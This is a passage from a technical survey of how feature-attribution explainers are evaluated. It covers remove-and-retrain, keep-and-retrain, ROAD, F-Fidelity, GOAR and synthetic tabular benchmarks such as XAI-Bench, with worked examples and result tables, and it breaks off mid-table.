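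Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. They think this applies to most uses of explainable AI. A biologist deciding which genes to test next, as in the leukaemia experiment, needs an explanation that is true to the data. An auditor may want to know whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, and observational scores can help detect this. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as a source of controversy, and compares them on four prediction tasks from US census data.

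For the loan applicant, ROAR answers the wrong question whenever the columns are redundant. For the biologist, it answers roughly the right one.

The difference also matters more for some models than for others. If the model in the three-column example computed ½x₁ + ½x₂, a faithful explainer would credit both columns and score well on ROAR. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues replaced the sparse model in their gene experiment with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated columns, interventional SHAP recovered more of the true genes. The objection is most serious for models that use only one of several correlated features, such as sparse regressions and small trees. If the features are independent, the two versions of SHAP agree and the conflict disappears.

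### A better score from less information

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that people can improve a method's ROAR score by processing its output in ways that cannot add any information about the model. Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If someone blurs a photograph without seeing the original scene, the result can't reveal more about the scene than the photograph did. For attributions, the inequality is

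I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Here A is the set of attribution scores, Z is the model and explainer that produced them, X is the input, and k is any processing step that uses only the scores and perhaps some independent random numbers.

Song and colleagues show that the ROAR score can nevertheless improve, using an example with two columns that are independent coin tosses and a label equal to the first. The original scores rank column 1 first in half of the cases and column 2 first in the other half, depending on Z. The retrained model's accuracy is 50% when column 1 is removed and 100% when column 2 is removed, so it averages 75%. Song and colleagues then replace the first score with the sum of the two, and the second with the same sum minus a tiny amount. The sum never varies, so the new scores are the same in every case and always rank column 1 first. They contain no information about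 Z, but accuracy after removal is always 50%, which is a better ROAR score.

One weakness of this example is that no accurate model would rely on column 2. The three-column table avoids that problem because a model that uses x₁ and a model that uses x₂ are both perfectly accurate. Suppose someone ignores the attribution scores and always removes columns in the order x₁, x₂, x₃. This order is the same for both models, so it can't distinguish them, but after two removals it leaves 50% accuracy, while a faithful explainer of either model leaves 75% on average. A fixed order that started with x₃ would do worse. The examples prove that a better retraining score need not mean a more informative attribution, but they don't show that this happens in practice.

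Song and colleagues applied two simple filters to attribution maps for photographs: a Gaussian filter, which averages neighbouring scores, and max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby. Three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels gave 81 comparisons for each filter. Max-pooling lowered the retrained accuracy in 74 of them and the Gaussian filter in 76. With ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to reduce leaks through the mask, the counts were 76 and 78. Some of the differences were small, and results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

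The explanation seems to be the shape of the removed area. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so scattered gaps leave most of a picture recognisable, whereas one large gap can hide the whole object. Song and colleagues compared two controls, neither of which uses the model, on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One removes random single pixels and the other removes a random rectangle of the same total area.

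| Share of image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

This is a serious problem for using scattered random pixels as the standard to beat. In the original ROAR experiments, the best methods reduced accuracy to about 5% after removing 90% of the pixels on Birdsnap, another set of bird photographs. A randomly placed blank rectangle reduced accuracy to about the same level on CUB-200, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the datasets and training procedures differ.

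Song and colleagues also measured how much the maps vary from pixel to pixel. This variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in retrained accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and removal level. The correlation alone doesn't show a flaw in the test, since objects are compact and a good map of one might well be smooth. The filtering experiment is stronger evidence, because the filters use no information about the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a smaller effect of the same kind. Its own method, InputIBA, did slightly worse under ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing InputIBA's maps closed most of the gap.

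### Does the effect need pixels?

Song and colleagues tested only images, and they say the bias may take a different form in text or graphs. Literal blurring makes no sense in a table, because averaging each column's score with those of its neighbours would give a different result if the columns were reordered, even though the data would be the same.

Blurring works on photographs because it groups redundant pixels together, and tables have groups of redundant columns too. The equivalent step for a table would be to average the scores within each group of correlated columns. In the three-column example, this changes the faithful scores from (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0) and lowers the retrained accuracy from 75% to 50%. The averaging uses only correlations in the data, not the model, so it can't make the scores more informative about which columns the model uses. The bias should therefore also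 affect tables with strong correlations, although this is a prediction, not an experimental result.

It also matters whether the ranking is fixed or varies by row. *AGOP-IxG* uses a fixed ranking and fills the removed columns with their training means. Because the mask is the same for every row, it can't leak anything about an individual label, and it has no shape that could improve its ROAR score. The ranking can still score better by removing a whole group of correlated columns early.

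Brain recordings fall in between, because they have an order in time. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) ran ROAR on EEG recordings from people with and without autism as they looked at emotional faces. It used an average attribution map for each group and compared the results with random patterns. If the random patterns scatter the removed points while the real maps are smooth, the maps could score better for the same reason that removing a rectangle scores better than removing scattered pixels. A fairer random control would be as smooth as the real map, for example the same map shifted to a random position.

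### What the defenders can answer

Hooker and colleagues rely partly on the random control, which offers some protection. In the three-column example, accuracy after two removals is 75% with the faithful ranking and 83% with a random one, so the faithful explainer still beats chance, although it loses to a wrong explainer.

However, a faithful ranking can reduce accuracy only slightly more than a random one. Suppose that a table has d columns, several of which are copies of the label while the rest are noise, and the model uses only one copy. A faithful explainer ranks that copy first and ties everything else at zero. After k removals, where k is at least the number of copies, the faithful ranking is d/k times as likely as a random one to have removed every copy. With 20 columns, 5 copies and 10 removals, the faithful ranking has a 3.3% chance of removing every copy and an expected accuracy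 of 98.4%, compared with 1.6% and 99.2% for the random one. An explainer that credits all five copies would reduce accuracy to 50%. Sarpong and Commey expect a faithful attribution to reduce accuracy by substantially more than random masking does. Here the difference would be less than one percentage point, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide.

Testing at several removal levels can reveal redundancy in the dataset. But removing features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ produces the same curve whether the model uses x₁, x₂ or both, so the curve can't show which explainer is right.

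For models that select features, Hooker and colleagues also suggest masking the inputs that the model ignores before retraining. This solves the three-column example. With x₂ and x₃ masked from the start, removing x₁ immediately lowers accuracy to 50%, and the faithful explainer wins. But the analyst has to know which inputs the model ignores. This is obvious in a sparse regression or a small tree, but for a large network it is part of what the explainer is supposed to find.

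Masking also fails if the model almost ignores a column. Suppose a linear model computes x₁ + 0.001x₂ + 0.01x₃ and predicts 1 if the result is above 0.5. It is perfectly accurate, and every column contributes, so there is nothing to mask. The size of their contributions ranks the columns x₁, x₃, x₂. After two removals x₂ remains, and the retrained model is 100% accurate, so the faithful ranking does worse than a random one. Hooker and colleagues considered the ordinary test valid for linear models, but it fails for this one. Training can produce such weights. If two columns are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions, so without a penalty on large weights the individual weights can be very unequal.

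The best defence of retraining is that some researchers, such as the biologist choosing genes to test, want to learn about the data. For her, it is no drawback that the retrained model can use genes the first model ignored. But then she doesn't need to explain a particular model, and ROAR has to be judged against ordinary feature selection methods. In the leukaemia experiment, Chen and colleagues spent six hours on the estimates needed for the observational scores, whereas tuning and fitting an elastic net took seconds and worked about as well. She would also need to watch for suppressor variables, because a retrained model can lose accuracy without them even though they are unrelated to drug response.

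## The case for changing the test: signed scores, leaking masks and fine-tuning

Some researchers accept the logic of remove-and-retrain (ROAR) and blame its odd results on details of the procedure. ROAR ranks features by signed score, so features that count against the predicted class stay in the data. It also usually removes different features from each example, so the positions of the gaps can reveal the label. Researchers have proposed remedies for both faults, and several of these also avoid full retraining.

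### Features that count against the prediction

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, which Cai, Ardoin and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, traces much of the trouble to negative scores. A feature that lowers the probability of the predicted class gets a negative score, however heavily the model relies on it, and ROAR removes it last. When ROAR removed the highest-scoring 90% of pixels from images of handwritten digits, what remained of a 7 looked like a 1, and what remained of a 9 looked like a 4. A network retrained on these images can learn to classify this kind of leftover 1 as a 7.

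The same thing can happen with a single yes/no feature. Suppose half the rows belong to class A and half to class B, and the feature is present in 40% of A and 60% of B, which makes it weak evidence for B. In rows of B it gets a positive score and ROAR blanks it, but in rows of A it gets a negative score and stays. Afterwards it appears in 40% of A and never in B, so any row that has it must belong to A. Its information about the class rises from 0.029 to 0.236 bits, and the best accuracy from this feature alone from 60% to 70%.

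Blanking stronger evidence lowers accuracy instead of raising it. If the feature is present in 20% of A and 80% of B, blanking it in B lowers the information from 0.278 to 0.108 bits and the accuracy from 80% to 60%. When the two shares add up to 100%, as they do here, blanking raises accuracy only if the feature is present in more than a third of A. The sign problem therefore comes mainly from weak evidence that both classes share.

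Cai and colleagues offer a theorem that such features become more informative, but it doesn't apply to the two-class example. The theorem covers features that contain more information about some other class than about the true one. With two classes, knowing whether a row belongs to A is the same as knowing whether it belongs to B, so no feature can contain more information about one than about the other.

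The proof, in their appendix, also relies on conditions that the theorem omits. It assumes that only two classes share the feature and that the feature occurs in more rows than the true class does. It then uses a first-order approximation that is accurate only if few rows lose the feature, so the result can fail when many do. In one example, three classes are equally common, and a feature is present in every row of B, 10% of A and none of C. The feature occurs in 36.7% of all rows, more than the 33.3% that belong to A, and it contains far more information about B than about A. The theorem predicts that blanking the feature in B will raise its information about A, but that information falls from 0.125 to 0.055 bits.

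The information is certain to rise if the feature was at least as common in the true class as in all the other classes taken together. This condition is mild for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because a feature that two of them share is rare overall. The condition normally fails in a two-class table, because a feature that counts against A is usually more common in B. The sign problem is therefore possible in tables about death or loan default, but much harder to predict.

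Even a feature that supports the true class can get a negative score. Most classifiers turn raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each output and divides it by their sum. Suppose the true class, A, and another class, B, both have a raw output of 0, so each has a 50% probability. A feature that adds 1 to A's output and 2 to B's lowers A's probability to 27%. The feature's score for A is positive if the analyst explains the raw output and negative if she explains the probability, so anyone who runs ROAR with signed scores needs to report which of the two they explained.

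### Ranking by size, or keeping instead of removing

The simplest remedy is to ignore the sign and rank features by the size of their scores. This works unchanged on tables. It also matters for fixed rankings there, because a column that raises the prediction for half the people and lowers it for the other half can have an average signed score of zero.

Ranking by size also casts doubt on part of the original ROAR study. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the methods that did far better than random, never produce negative scores, so ROAR already ranked their scores by size. Cai and colleagues argue that mixing signed and unsigned methods made ROAR seem better at distinguishing explainers than it is. They also think the mixing led Hooker and colleagues to dismiss keep and retrain too quickly.

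Keep and retrain is their other remedy because it keeps the positive evidence and drops the negative. They compared it with ROAR on small images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 and STL10 (both objects and animals). The table gives percentage accuracy after retraining. "Removed" means without the top 90% of pixels (lower is better), and "kept" means with only the top 10% (higher is better).

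| Ranking | MNIST removed | MNIST kept | CIFAR10 removed | CIFAR10 kept | STL10 removed | STL10 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.62 | 78.62 | 63.34 | 63.34 | 60.19 | 60.19 |
| Gradient | 88.93 | 94.38 | 74.05 | 72.58 | 62.16 | 60.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.30 | 97.34 | 84.16 | 83.45 | 65.85 | 62.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.02 | 98.99 | 79.54 | 83.86 | 60.66 | 71.99 |

Under ROAR, all three methods do worse than random on every dataset, as in the original study. Under keep and retrain, they all do at least as well as random, and Integrated Gradients ranks first on every dataset. On CIFAR10, though, it is effectively tied with SmoothGrad, because its lead is only 0.41 points and its results have a standard deviation of 1.10.

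Cai and colleagues also suggest reading both tests together. If an explainer gets the signs right, the pixels it ranks highest should be more useful than those it ranks lowest, so accuracy should be higher in the "kept" column. Integrated Gradients passes on all three datasets, while the gradient and SmoothGrad fail on CIFAR10 and STL10. This check is sensible and requires no further experiments once someone has run both tests.

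Neither remedy deals with redundant columns, a limit that Cai and colleagues acknowledge for ranking by size.

### Fine-tuning the explained model

A more ambitious change is to fine-tune the explained model instead of training new models from scratch. Cai and colleagues do this by training it a little further on the altered data. One version updates the whole network using 20% of the training examples. Another updates only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction, using 10% of the examples and a tenth of the usual training rounds. This second version is about 100 times as fast as keep and retrain.

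Updating only the last layer also partly answers the objection that ROAR tests the data instead of the model. In the table where x₁ and x₂ both equal the label, suppose a network's hidden layer passes on x₁ and nothing from x₂. When x₁ is removed, a network trained from scratch switches to x₂, but the original network's last layer can't, because no information about x₂ reaches it. Accuracy therefore falls to 50% as soon as x₁ is removed, and the faithful explainer scores best. This only partly solves the problem, because hidden layers can pass on information that the last layer doesn't currently use, and fine-tuning can make the last layer use it.

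On tabular data, how this remedy works depends on the type of model. A logistic regression has only one layer, so fine-tuning it is the same as retraining it. A decision tree has no last layer, so the nearest equivalent would be to keep the tree's splits and refit only the predictions in its leaves. A stump that splits on column A could not then switch to an identical column D.

The methods differ more clearly on images with this kind of fine-tuning. Keeping only the top 10% of pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients gave accuracies of 96.47% on MNIST, 31.57% on CIFAR10 and 36.26% on STL10, compared with 32.87%, 19.12% and 15.30% for a random ranking. Removing pixels by size of score worked less well. On CIFAR10, with 90% of pixels removed, none of the three methods reduced accuracy more than random removal did.

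On ImageNet, the results depended on the network. Cai and colleagues tested ResNet50, a convolutional network, and SwinT, a transformer that processes an image in patches. The figures below are for fine-tuning the last layer while keeping the highest-scoring pixels. Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds random noise to the points along the path and averages the results.

| Ranking | ResNet50, half kept | ResNet50, 10% kept | SwinT, half kept | SwinT, 10% kept |
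|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.11% | 12.98% | 45.39% | 8.01% |
| Integrated Gradients | 50.13% | 24.74% | 52.03% | 9.92% |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 56.09% | 35.61% | 68.54% | 42.92% |

Integrated Gradients is close to random on SwinT, and it did slightly worse than random when half the pixels were removed by the size of their scores. Cai and colleagues suggest that much of the path from the baseline to the image may cross a region where the output barely changes, so the gradients there are uninformative. They also suggest that effects can cancel. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

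These explanations are plausible, but the overall argument is circular. Cai and colleagues count Integrated Gradients' first place on the small images as evidence for the tests, because theory predicts that result, but they blame Integrated Gradients when it fails on SwinT. Someone who distrusted the tests could blame the tests for that failure instead. A stronger validation would use models whose important features are known, which is much easier to arrange with tables than with photographs.

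### Gaps that give away the label

The other fault affects only per-sample rankings. Suppose a table records each of a patient's kidneys as 1 if diseased and 0 if healthy, and the label is the diseased side. Each patient has exactly one diseased kidney, and the two sides are equally common. A model compares the two readings, and a faithful explainer with a baseline of zero ranks the 1 first, so ROAR removes it.

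| Diseased side | Original row (left, right) | Fill value 0.5, the column average | Fill value 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

With a fill value of 0.5, a retrained model can classify every row correctly by which cell contains 0.5, so ROAR gives a good explainer the worst possible score. With a fill value of 0, the rows are identical and accuracy falls to 50%.

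Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this problem with an object on the left or right of a picture. They split what remains after removal into three parts:

I(x′; y) = I(x′; y | M) + I(M; y) − I(M; y | x′)

Here x′ is the altered example, y is the label, and M is the mask, the pattern of gaps. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third subtracts the part of the mask's information that the altered example hides. In the kidney table, a fill value of 0.5 gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a fill value of 0 gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

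The leak is large on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR10 pictures from the masks alone. With masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images. Another network identified almost perfectly which pixels had been filled with a constant, so the fill value did very little to hide the mask.

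Besides hurting good explainers under ROAR, leaks can help bad ones under keep and retrain. An explainer could rank one irrelevant column first whenever the model predicts class A and another whenever it predicts class B. The retrained model would be as accurate as the original without using any real evidence. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found something close to this in L2X, a method that trains one network to select features and another to predict from them. On handwritten digits, L2X kept a single pixel per image and still reached 96.0% accuracy, because the choice of pixel encoded the digit.

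An explainer can also omit a feature that determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is high, heart imaging may best predict death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. An explainer that selects imaging in the first case and the X-ray in the second reveals the troponin result without selecting troponin, so keep and retrain would not penalise the omission.

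### Filling the gaps more carefully

As a remedy, Rong and colleagues propose Remove and Debias (ROAD), which makes the gaps hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the averages.

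On CIFAR10, this made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the pixels each method scored highest first, and again by removing the lowest-scored pixels first. With retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders rose from −0.01 with a constant fill value to 0.61 with the new one. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 for removing the highest-scored pixels first and 0.94 for removing the lowest-scored first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

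Results on the second dataset, Food-101, are less encouraging. Skipping retraining still made little difference, but without retraining, the correlation between the two removal orders was −0.03, compared with 0.32 for a constant fill value. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease, which seems to understate the change. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because an explainer can be especially good at finding unimportant pixels. That is fair, but consistency was one of the main arguments for ROAD, and the version they recommend showed none on the larger images.

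Hiding the gaps with a better fill value doesn't remove the advantage of smooth attribution maps either, because, as Song and colleagues point out, blurring changes the map before ROAD fills anything in. They recommend reporting each map's smoothness alongside its score. For a table, the equivalent would be reporting how early each ranking removes whole groups of correlated columns.

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) regard ROAD as usable only on images, because table columns have no neighbours. A version for tables would have to predict each missing value from the remaining columns, much as Borgonovo and colleagues do when they shuffle columns. For a yes/no column, it would need to draw a 0 or a 1, since a value such as 0.3 would reveal that the original was missing.

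Such a version would fail on redundant features. If x₁ and x₂ are identical, removing x₁ and predicting it from x₂ restores the same value. The original model stays 100% accurate, and the faithful explainer again scores worse than one that shares the credit. Careful filling would stop the leak and avoid retraining, but it would repeat the failure that critics of retraining object to. A fixed ranking stops the leak more simply on tabular data, but it tests only the average ranking.

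### Training on random gaps

A model can also learn to handle missing features from data in which they are removed at random, independently of any explainer. Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on data in which each feature is missing with a probability of one half. These gaps don't encode the label, so the evaluator does not learn to predict the label from which features are missing, and the same evaluator can be used to test every explainer.

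Random masking is poorly suited to tests that remove most of a table's columns. With 14 columns, fewer than one in a thousand random masks leave exactly one column visible, so the evaluator would get very little training on the single-column rows that matter most when a test keeps only the top-ranked column.

An explainer can also get a high EVAL-X score without describing the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports an experiment on film reviews in which the "explanation" was the words most strongly associated with the predicted label. The method used only the model's predictions, yet its scores stayed above the cutoff for catching encoded labels at every length from 10 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words). An explainer for tabular data could do the same by picking the values most typical of the predicted class.

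*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the explained model by fine-tuning it once on inputs with randomly removed features, then testing every explainer on the fine-tuned model. To keep the test inputs similar to those used in fine-tuning, it removes only a random subset of the top-ranked features and caps the number removed. If the cap is 10% of 100 columns and an explainer marks 40 as important, the test removes a random 10 of those 40.

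They checked the method by adding increasing amounts of noise to the scores of a reasonable explainer, so they knew in advance how the noisy versions should rank. On CIFAR-100 photographs with Grad-CAM, removing the top pixels under ROAR ranked the versions in almost exactly the reverse order. F-Fidelity's ranking was broadly right, with a correlation of 0.60 to the correct order.

Unlike most of these remedies, F-Fidelity has also been tested on data other than images. On PAM, a dataset of readings from 17 body sensors during eight kinds of activity, all the tests, including ROAR and a plain removal test, recovered the correct order when Zheng and colleagues combined the removal levels. On Boiler, a dataset on mechanical faults, all the tests did well when the top-ranked features were removed. When those features were kept instead, the correlation with the correct order was only 0.22 for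 the plain test and 0.36 for ROAR, compared with 0.86 for F-Fidelity. On sentences from film reviews, the plain test already got the order right, so fine-tuning had nothing to improve. This suggests that some datasets need a repaired test much more than others, although telling a good explanation from a noisy copy is easier than comparing two different explainers.

Fine-tuning on random gaps has a drawback for tables with redundant columns. In many training rows x₁ is missing and x₂ is present, so a model that relied only on x₁ will learn to use x₂ as a backup. The cap is also a problem, because in a table of 14 columns a 10% cap lets the test remove only one value per row, and removing one of two copies then changes nothing.

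Other work beyond images uses simpler versions of these ideas. For time series, *AnchorMoE* (2026) retrains a shared evaluator on the top 20% of time steps and masks the rest. This is a keep-and-retrain test, and the mask can still leak information because the kept steps differ between examples. GInX-Eval applies fine-tuning to graphs, and Recursive ROAR recomputes the attributions after each round of retraining to deal with redundancy.

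### Shifting the data instead of deleting it

GOAR leaves no gaps in the data. Park and colleagues object that ROAR deletes values completely or not at all, and that its results depend on the choice of coordinates. If either of two features can separate the classes, accuracy falls only after both are gone, so scores of (1, 2) and (2, 1) get the same result. GOAR treats the scores as a direction and gradually moves each example the opposite way. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, then makes the shifted example look realistic again. GOAR then trains a new model and counts the examples misclassified at any stage so far.

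Park and colleagues tested GOAR on tables as well as images. They used a model with known feature importance on the Adult Income data and compared each test's results with how well explainers identified the most important features. The correlation was 0.97 for GOAR and −0.75 for ROAR, so ROAR tended to rate the worse explainers higher.

That is a strong result, but GOAR suits gradients better than other attribution scores. A gradient is a direction in which to change the input. An Integrated Gradients score for blood pressure is an amount of predicted risk, so subtracting it from a blood pressure reading makes little sense. Yes/no columns are also a problem because they can't change gradually. Park and colleagues accept that removing individual features is reasonable when the aim is to rank them, and that is usually the aim with tabular data. Their objection about coordinates also matters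 less for tables, because few people want an explanation in terms of a mixture of age and income.

### When the fill value and the baseline differ

Cai and colleagues object more generally to ROAD and GOAR. Many explainers measure contributions from a baseline, and a test that replaces features with values other than that baseline measures a different change. Suppose a linear model has a coefficient of 0.01 for systolic blood pressure, and a patient's reading is 121 when the average is 120. Integrated Gradients gives blood pressure a score of 1.21 with a baseline of zero, but 0.01 with the average as the baseline. If the test fills gaps with the average and uses the zero-baseline ranking, it may remove blood pressure first even though this barely changes the row. The explainer then does badly because the test uses a different baseline, even if its score is correct for its own.

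Matching the fill value to the baseline creates a different bias. Cai and colleagues used the fill value as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad have no baseline to match. This could explain some of Integrated Gradients' lead on the small images. Repeating the test with other fill values would show how much, and on tabular data this takes little enough compute to do routinely.

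## Does the score agree with known feature importance? Evidence from tabular data

Researchers who generate a synthetic table know exactly how its columns depend on each other, so they can compute a trained model's exact Shapley values, which they could only estimate for real data. They can then test remove-and-retrain (ROAR) directly by checking whether the explainers that come closest to these values also get the best ROAR scores.

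### Tables with exact Shapley values

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, introduced a suite of such tables called XAI-Bench. In the basic version, every column follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair of columns has the same correlation ρ, which the user sets. The label is a chosen function of the columns. In the five-column "nonlinear additive" dataset it is

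y = sin(x₁) + |x₂| + x₃² + exp(x₄)

rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The fifth column has no effect on the label.

Exact observational Shapley values require knowing how the unknown columns vary given the known ones. An analyst can only estimate this in real tables of continuous measurements, because hardly any two rows share the same values. In XAI-Bench, a formula gives it exactly. For example, if ρ is 0.5 and one of five columns is unknown, its expected value is 0.2 times the sum of the other four. The exact calculation suits only small tables, because the number of sets of known columns doubles with each extra column, from 32 for five columns to 4,096 for twelve.

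Liu and colleagues gave each explainer two scores, and higher is better for both. The Shapley score is the correlation between the explainer's attributions for a row and the exact Shapley values for that row. The ROAR score is the area under the retrained models' curve. To compute it, they ranked the features separately for each sample and replaced the top-ranked cells with the values expected from the remaining cells. Redundancy affects the ROAR score even here, because at a correlation of 0.5 between columns, any four of the five columns together explain 40% of the variance of the fifth.

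Two more datasets are simulated versions of real ones, with the same correlations between columns. The wine data has 11 columns and a quality rating, and the forest fire data has 12 columns and the area burned.

Besides SHAP and LIME, the study covered L2X, breakDown, MAPLE and SHAPR, but not Integrated Gradients. BreakDown picks columns greedily by their effect on the output. MAPLE combines a search for similar rows with a selection of relevant columns. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that allows for dependence between columns.

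| Explainer | Additive, ROAR | Additive, Shapley | Fires, ROAR | Fires, Shapley | Wine, ROAR | Wine, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.465 | 0.930 | not tested | not tested | 0.549 | 0.945 |
| SHAP | 0.455 | 0.810 | 0.615 | 0.870 | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| LIME | 0.432 | 0.711 | 0.616 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| MAPLE | 0.432 | 0.530 | 0.696 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.685 |
| Random | 0.380 | 0.004 | 0.575 | 0.012 | 0.698 | 0.004 |
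| L2X | 0.365 | −0.014 | 0.534 | 0.031 | 0.664 | −0.108 |
| breakDown | 0.329 | −0.127 | 0.604 | 0.105 | 0.625 | −0.064 |

Liu and colleagues report both scores but not the rank correlation between them. Calculated from their reported scores, it is about 0.99 on the nonlinear additive data, 0.77 on the simulated fires and 0.11 on the simulated wine.

### How far to trust the three correlations

The low correlation on wine (0.11) is mainly due to SHAPR. It has the best Shapley score (0.945), but its ROAR score of 0.549 is far below the 0.698 of a random ranking. That gap is almost five times the standard deviation of either score, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Without SHAPR, the correlation on wine rises to 0.77, the same as on the fire data, where the comparison did not include SHAPR. The two datasets may therefore differ much less than the original correlations indicate.

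SHAPR's low score is odd because ROAR ought to favour SHAPR. The exact values in this comparison are observational, which is the version that SHAPR tries to estimate and that retraining roughly corresponds to. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the score. The wine model is a decision tree, which may ignore some columns, but SHAP did well on the same kind of tree.

The near-perfect agreement on the additive data is also less certain than it appears. SHAPR leads SHAP by 0.010 under ROAR, but each score has a standard deviation of 0.054. The strength of evidence from such gaps depends on the number of trials, which the paper gives as ten in one place and three in another. If the trials are independent, SHAP's lead over the random ranking is about 3.2 standard errors with ten trials but only 1.7 with three.

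On the fire data, LIME leads SHAP by 0.001 under ROAR. If the two swapped ranks, the correlation would be 0.89 instead of 0.77. With only six explainers, two random orderings would have a correlation of 0.77 or more about one time in twenty.

ROAR mostly separates explainers that track the Shapley values from those that don't. SHAP, LIME and MAPLE beat the random ranking under ROAR on all three datasets, and their Shapley scores are all above 0.5. L2X never beats the random ranking, and its Shapley scores are close to zero or negative. (Liu and colleagues trained L2X on 1,000 rows, whereas its inventors used a million.) ROAR is much worse at ordering the good explainers. On both imitation datasets it puts MAPLE first, although SHAP is closer to the exact values.

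The datasets also come with different types of model, a neural network for the additive data and decision trees for the other two, so the weaker agreement could be due to the trees, the data or both. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining may be a poor way to evaluate explainers when columns are highly correlated.

It is also somewhat unclear how the ROAR score is calculated. The main text describes an area under a curve of the retrained model's performance. A good explainer should make the area under an accuracy curve smaller, so "higher is better" makes sense only if the curve shows error. The appendix gives a different formula, which counts how often the change in the prediction grows from one column to the next. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) lists two ROAR scores for XAI-Bench, one based on correlation and one on this kind of count. The published numbers look more like areas.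 A random ranking should get about 0.5 on the count, and it does without retraining (0.525 to 0.537), but its ROAR scores range from 0.380 to 0.698.

### What counts as the true importance

Shapley values are only one definition of importance, and the observational version gives credit to correlated columns that the model ignores. If the network for the additive data ignores x₅, an explainer will score lower for correctly giving x₅ zero importance. XAI-Bench also supports the interventional version, so a researcher could repeat the comparison with it.

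Agarwal and colleagues report that earlier research called XAI-Bench unreliable because a trained model may not follow the rule used to label the data. They make the same objection to synthetic datasets in general. This objection is weaker against the Shapley scores, because Liu and colleagues compute them from the trained model's own outputs.

OpenXAI instead uses synthetic data that forms well-separated clusters and has independent columns. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on this data will follow the labelling rule. However, independent columns remove the redundancy that causes ROAR the most trouble, so success on such data would be weak evidence that ROAR works on real tables. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, add that the answer key may not match an imperfect model. They build small neural networks by hand to fit each synthetic table, so they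 know exactly what each network does. This works well for testing an explainer, but it can't easily validate ROAR, because retraining would replace the handmade network with a trained one.

Even when a model is fully known, people can disagree about the correct explanation of its predictions. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which proposes a rival explainer, objects that OpenXAI's comparisons with a known answer treat one explanation as ideal for every row. Explainers that always return the same scores then beat SHAP, although they can't explain an individual prediction. A linear model's coefficients, for example, are the same for every row, so an explainer that correctly accounts for each person's distance from the average would fail to match them.

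### Three invented tasks with a different answer key

*AGOP-IxG*, published by Raj Kiran Gupta Katakam in May 2026, compares explainers with known feature importance, taken from the rule used to label the data. It also runs ROAR on two real tabular datasets. The title refers to Katakam's own explainer, a variant of gradient times input that first filters out directions in which the network's output rarely changes across the training data.

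Each invented table has 5,000 rows, 20 columns and three classes. Every class has a score that depends on a few columns, and a row's label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added. In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of the first five columns. The sparse task uses nonlinear functions of five columns, such as sin(x₀) + x₁². The interaction task uses six columns, and its scores include products of columns, such as x₀x₁ + x₂. The remaining 14 or 15 columns are noise.

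For the linear task, the answer key is the absolute value of each column's weight for the class times the column's distance from its average. For the other two tasks, Katakam replaces the weight with the slope of the true score function. The table shows each explainer's average rank correlation with the key and the share of its total score given to noise columns, over four runs.

| Task | LIME, correlation | SHAP, correlation | Integrated Gradients, correlation | LIME, noise share | SHAP, noise share | Integrated Gradients, noise share |
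|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
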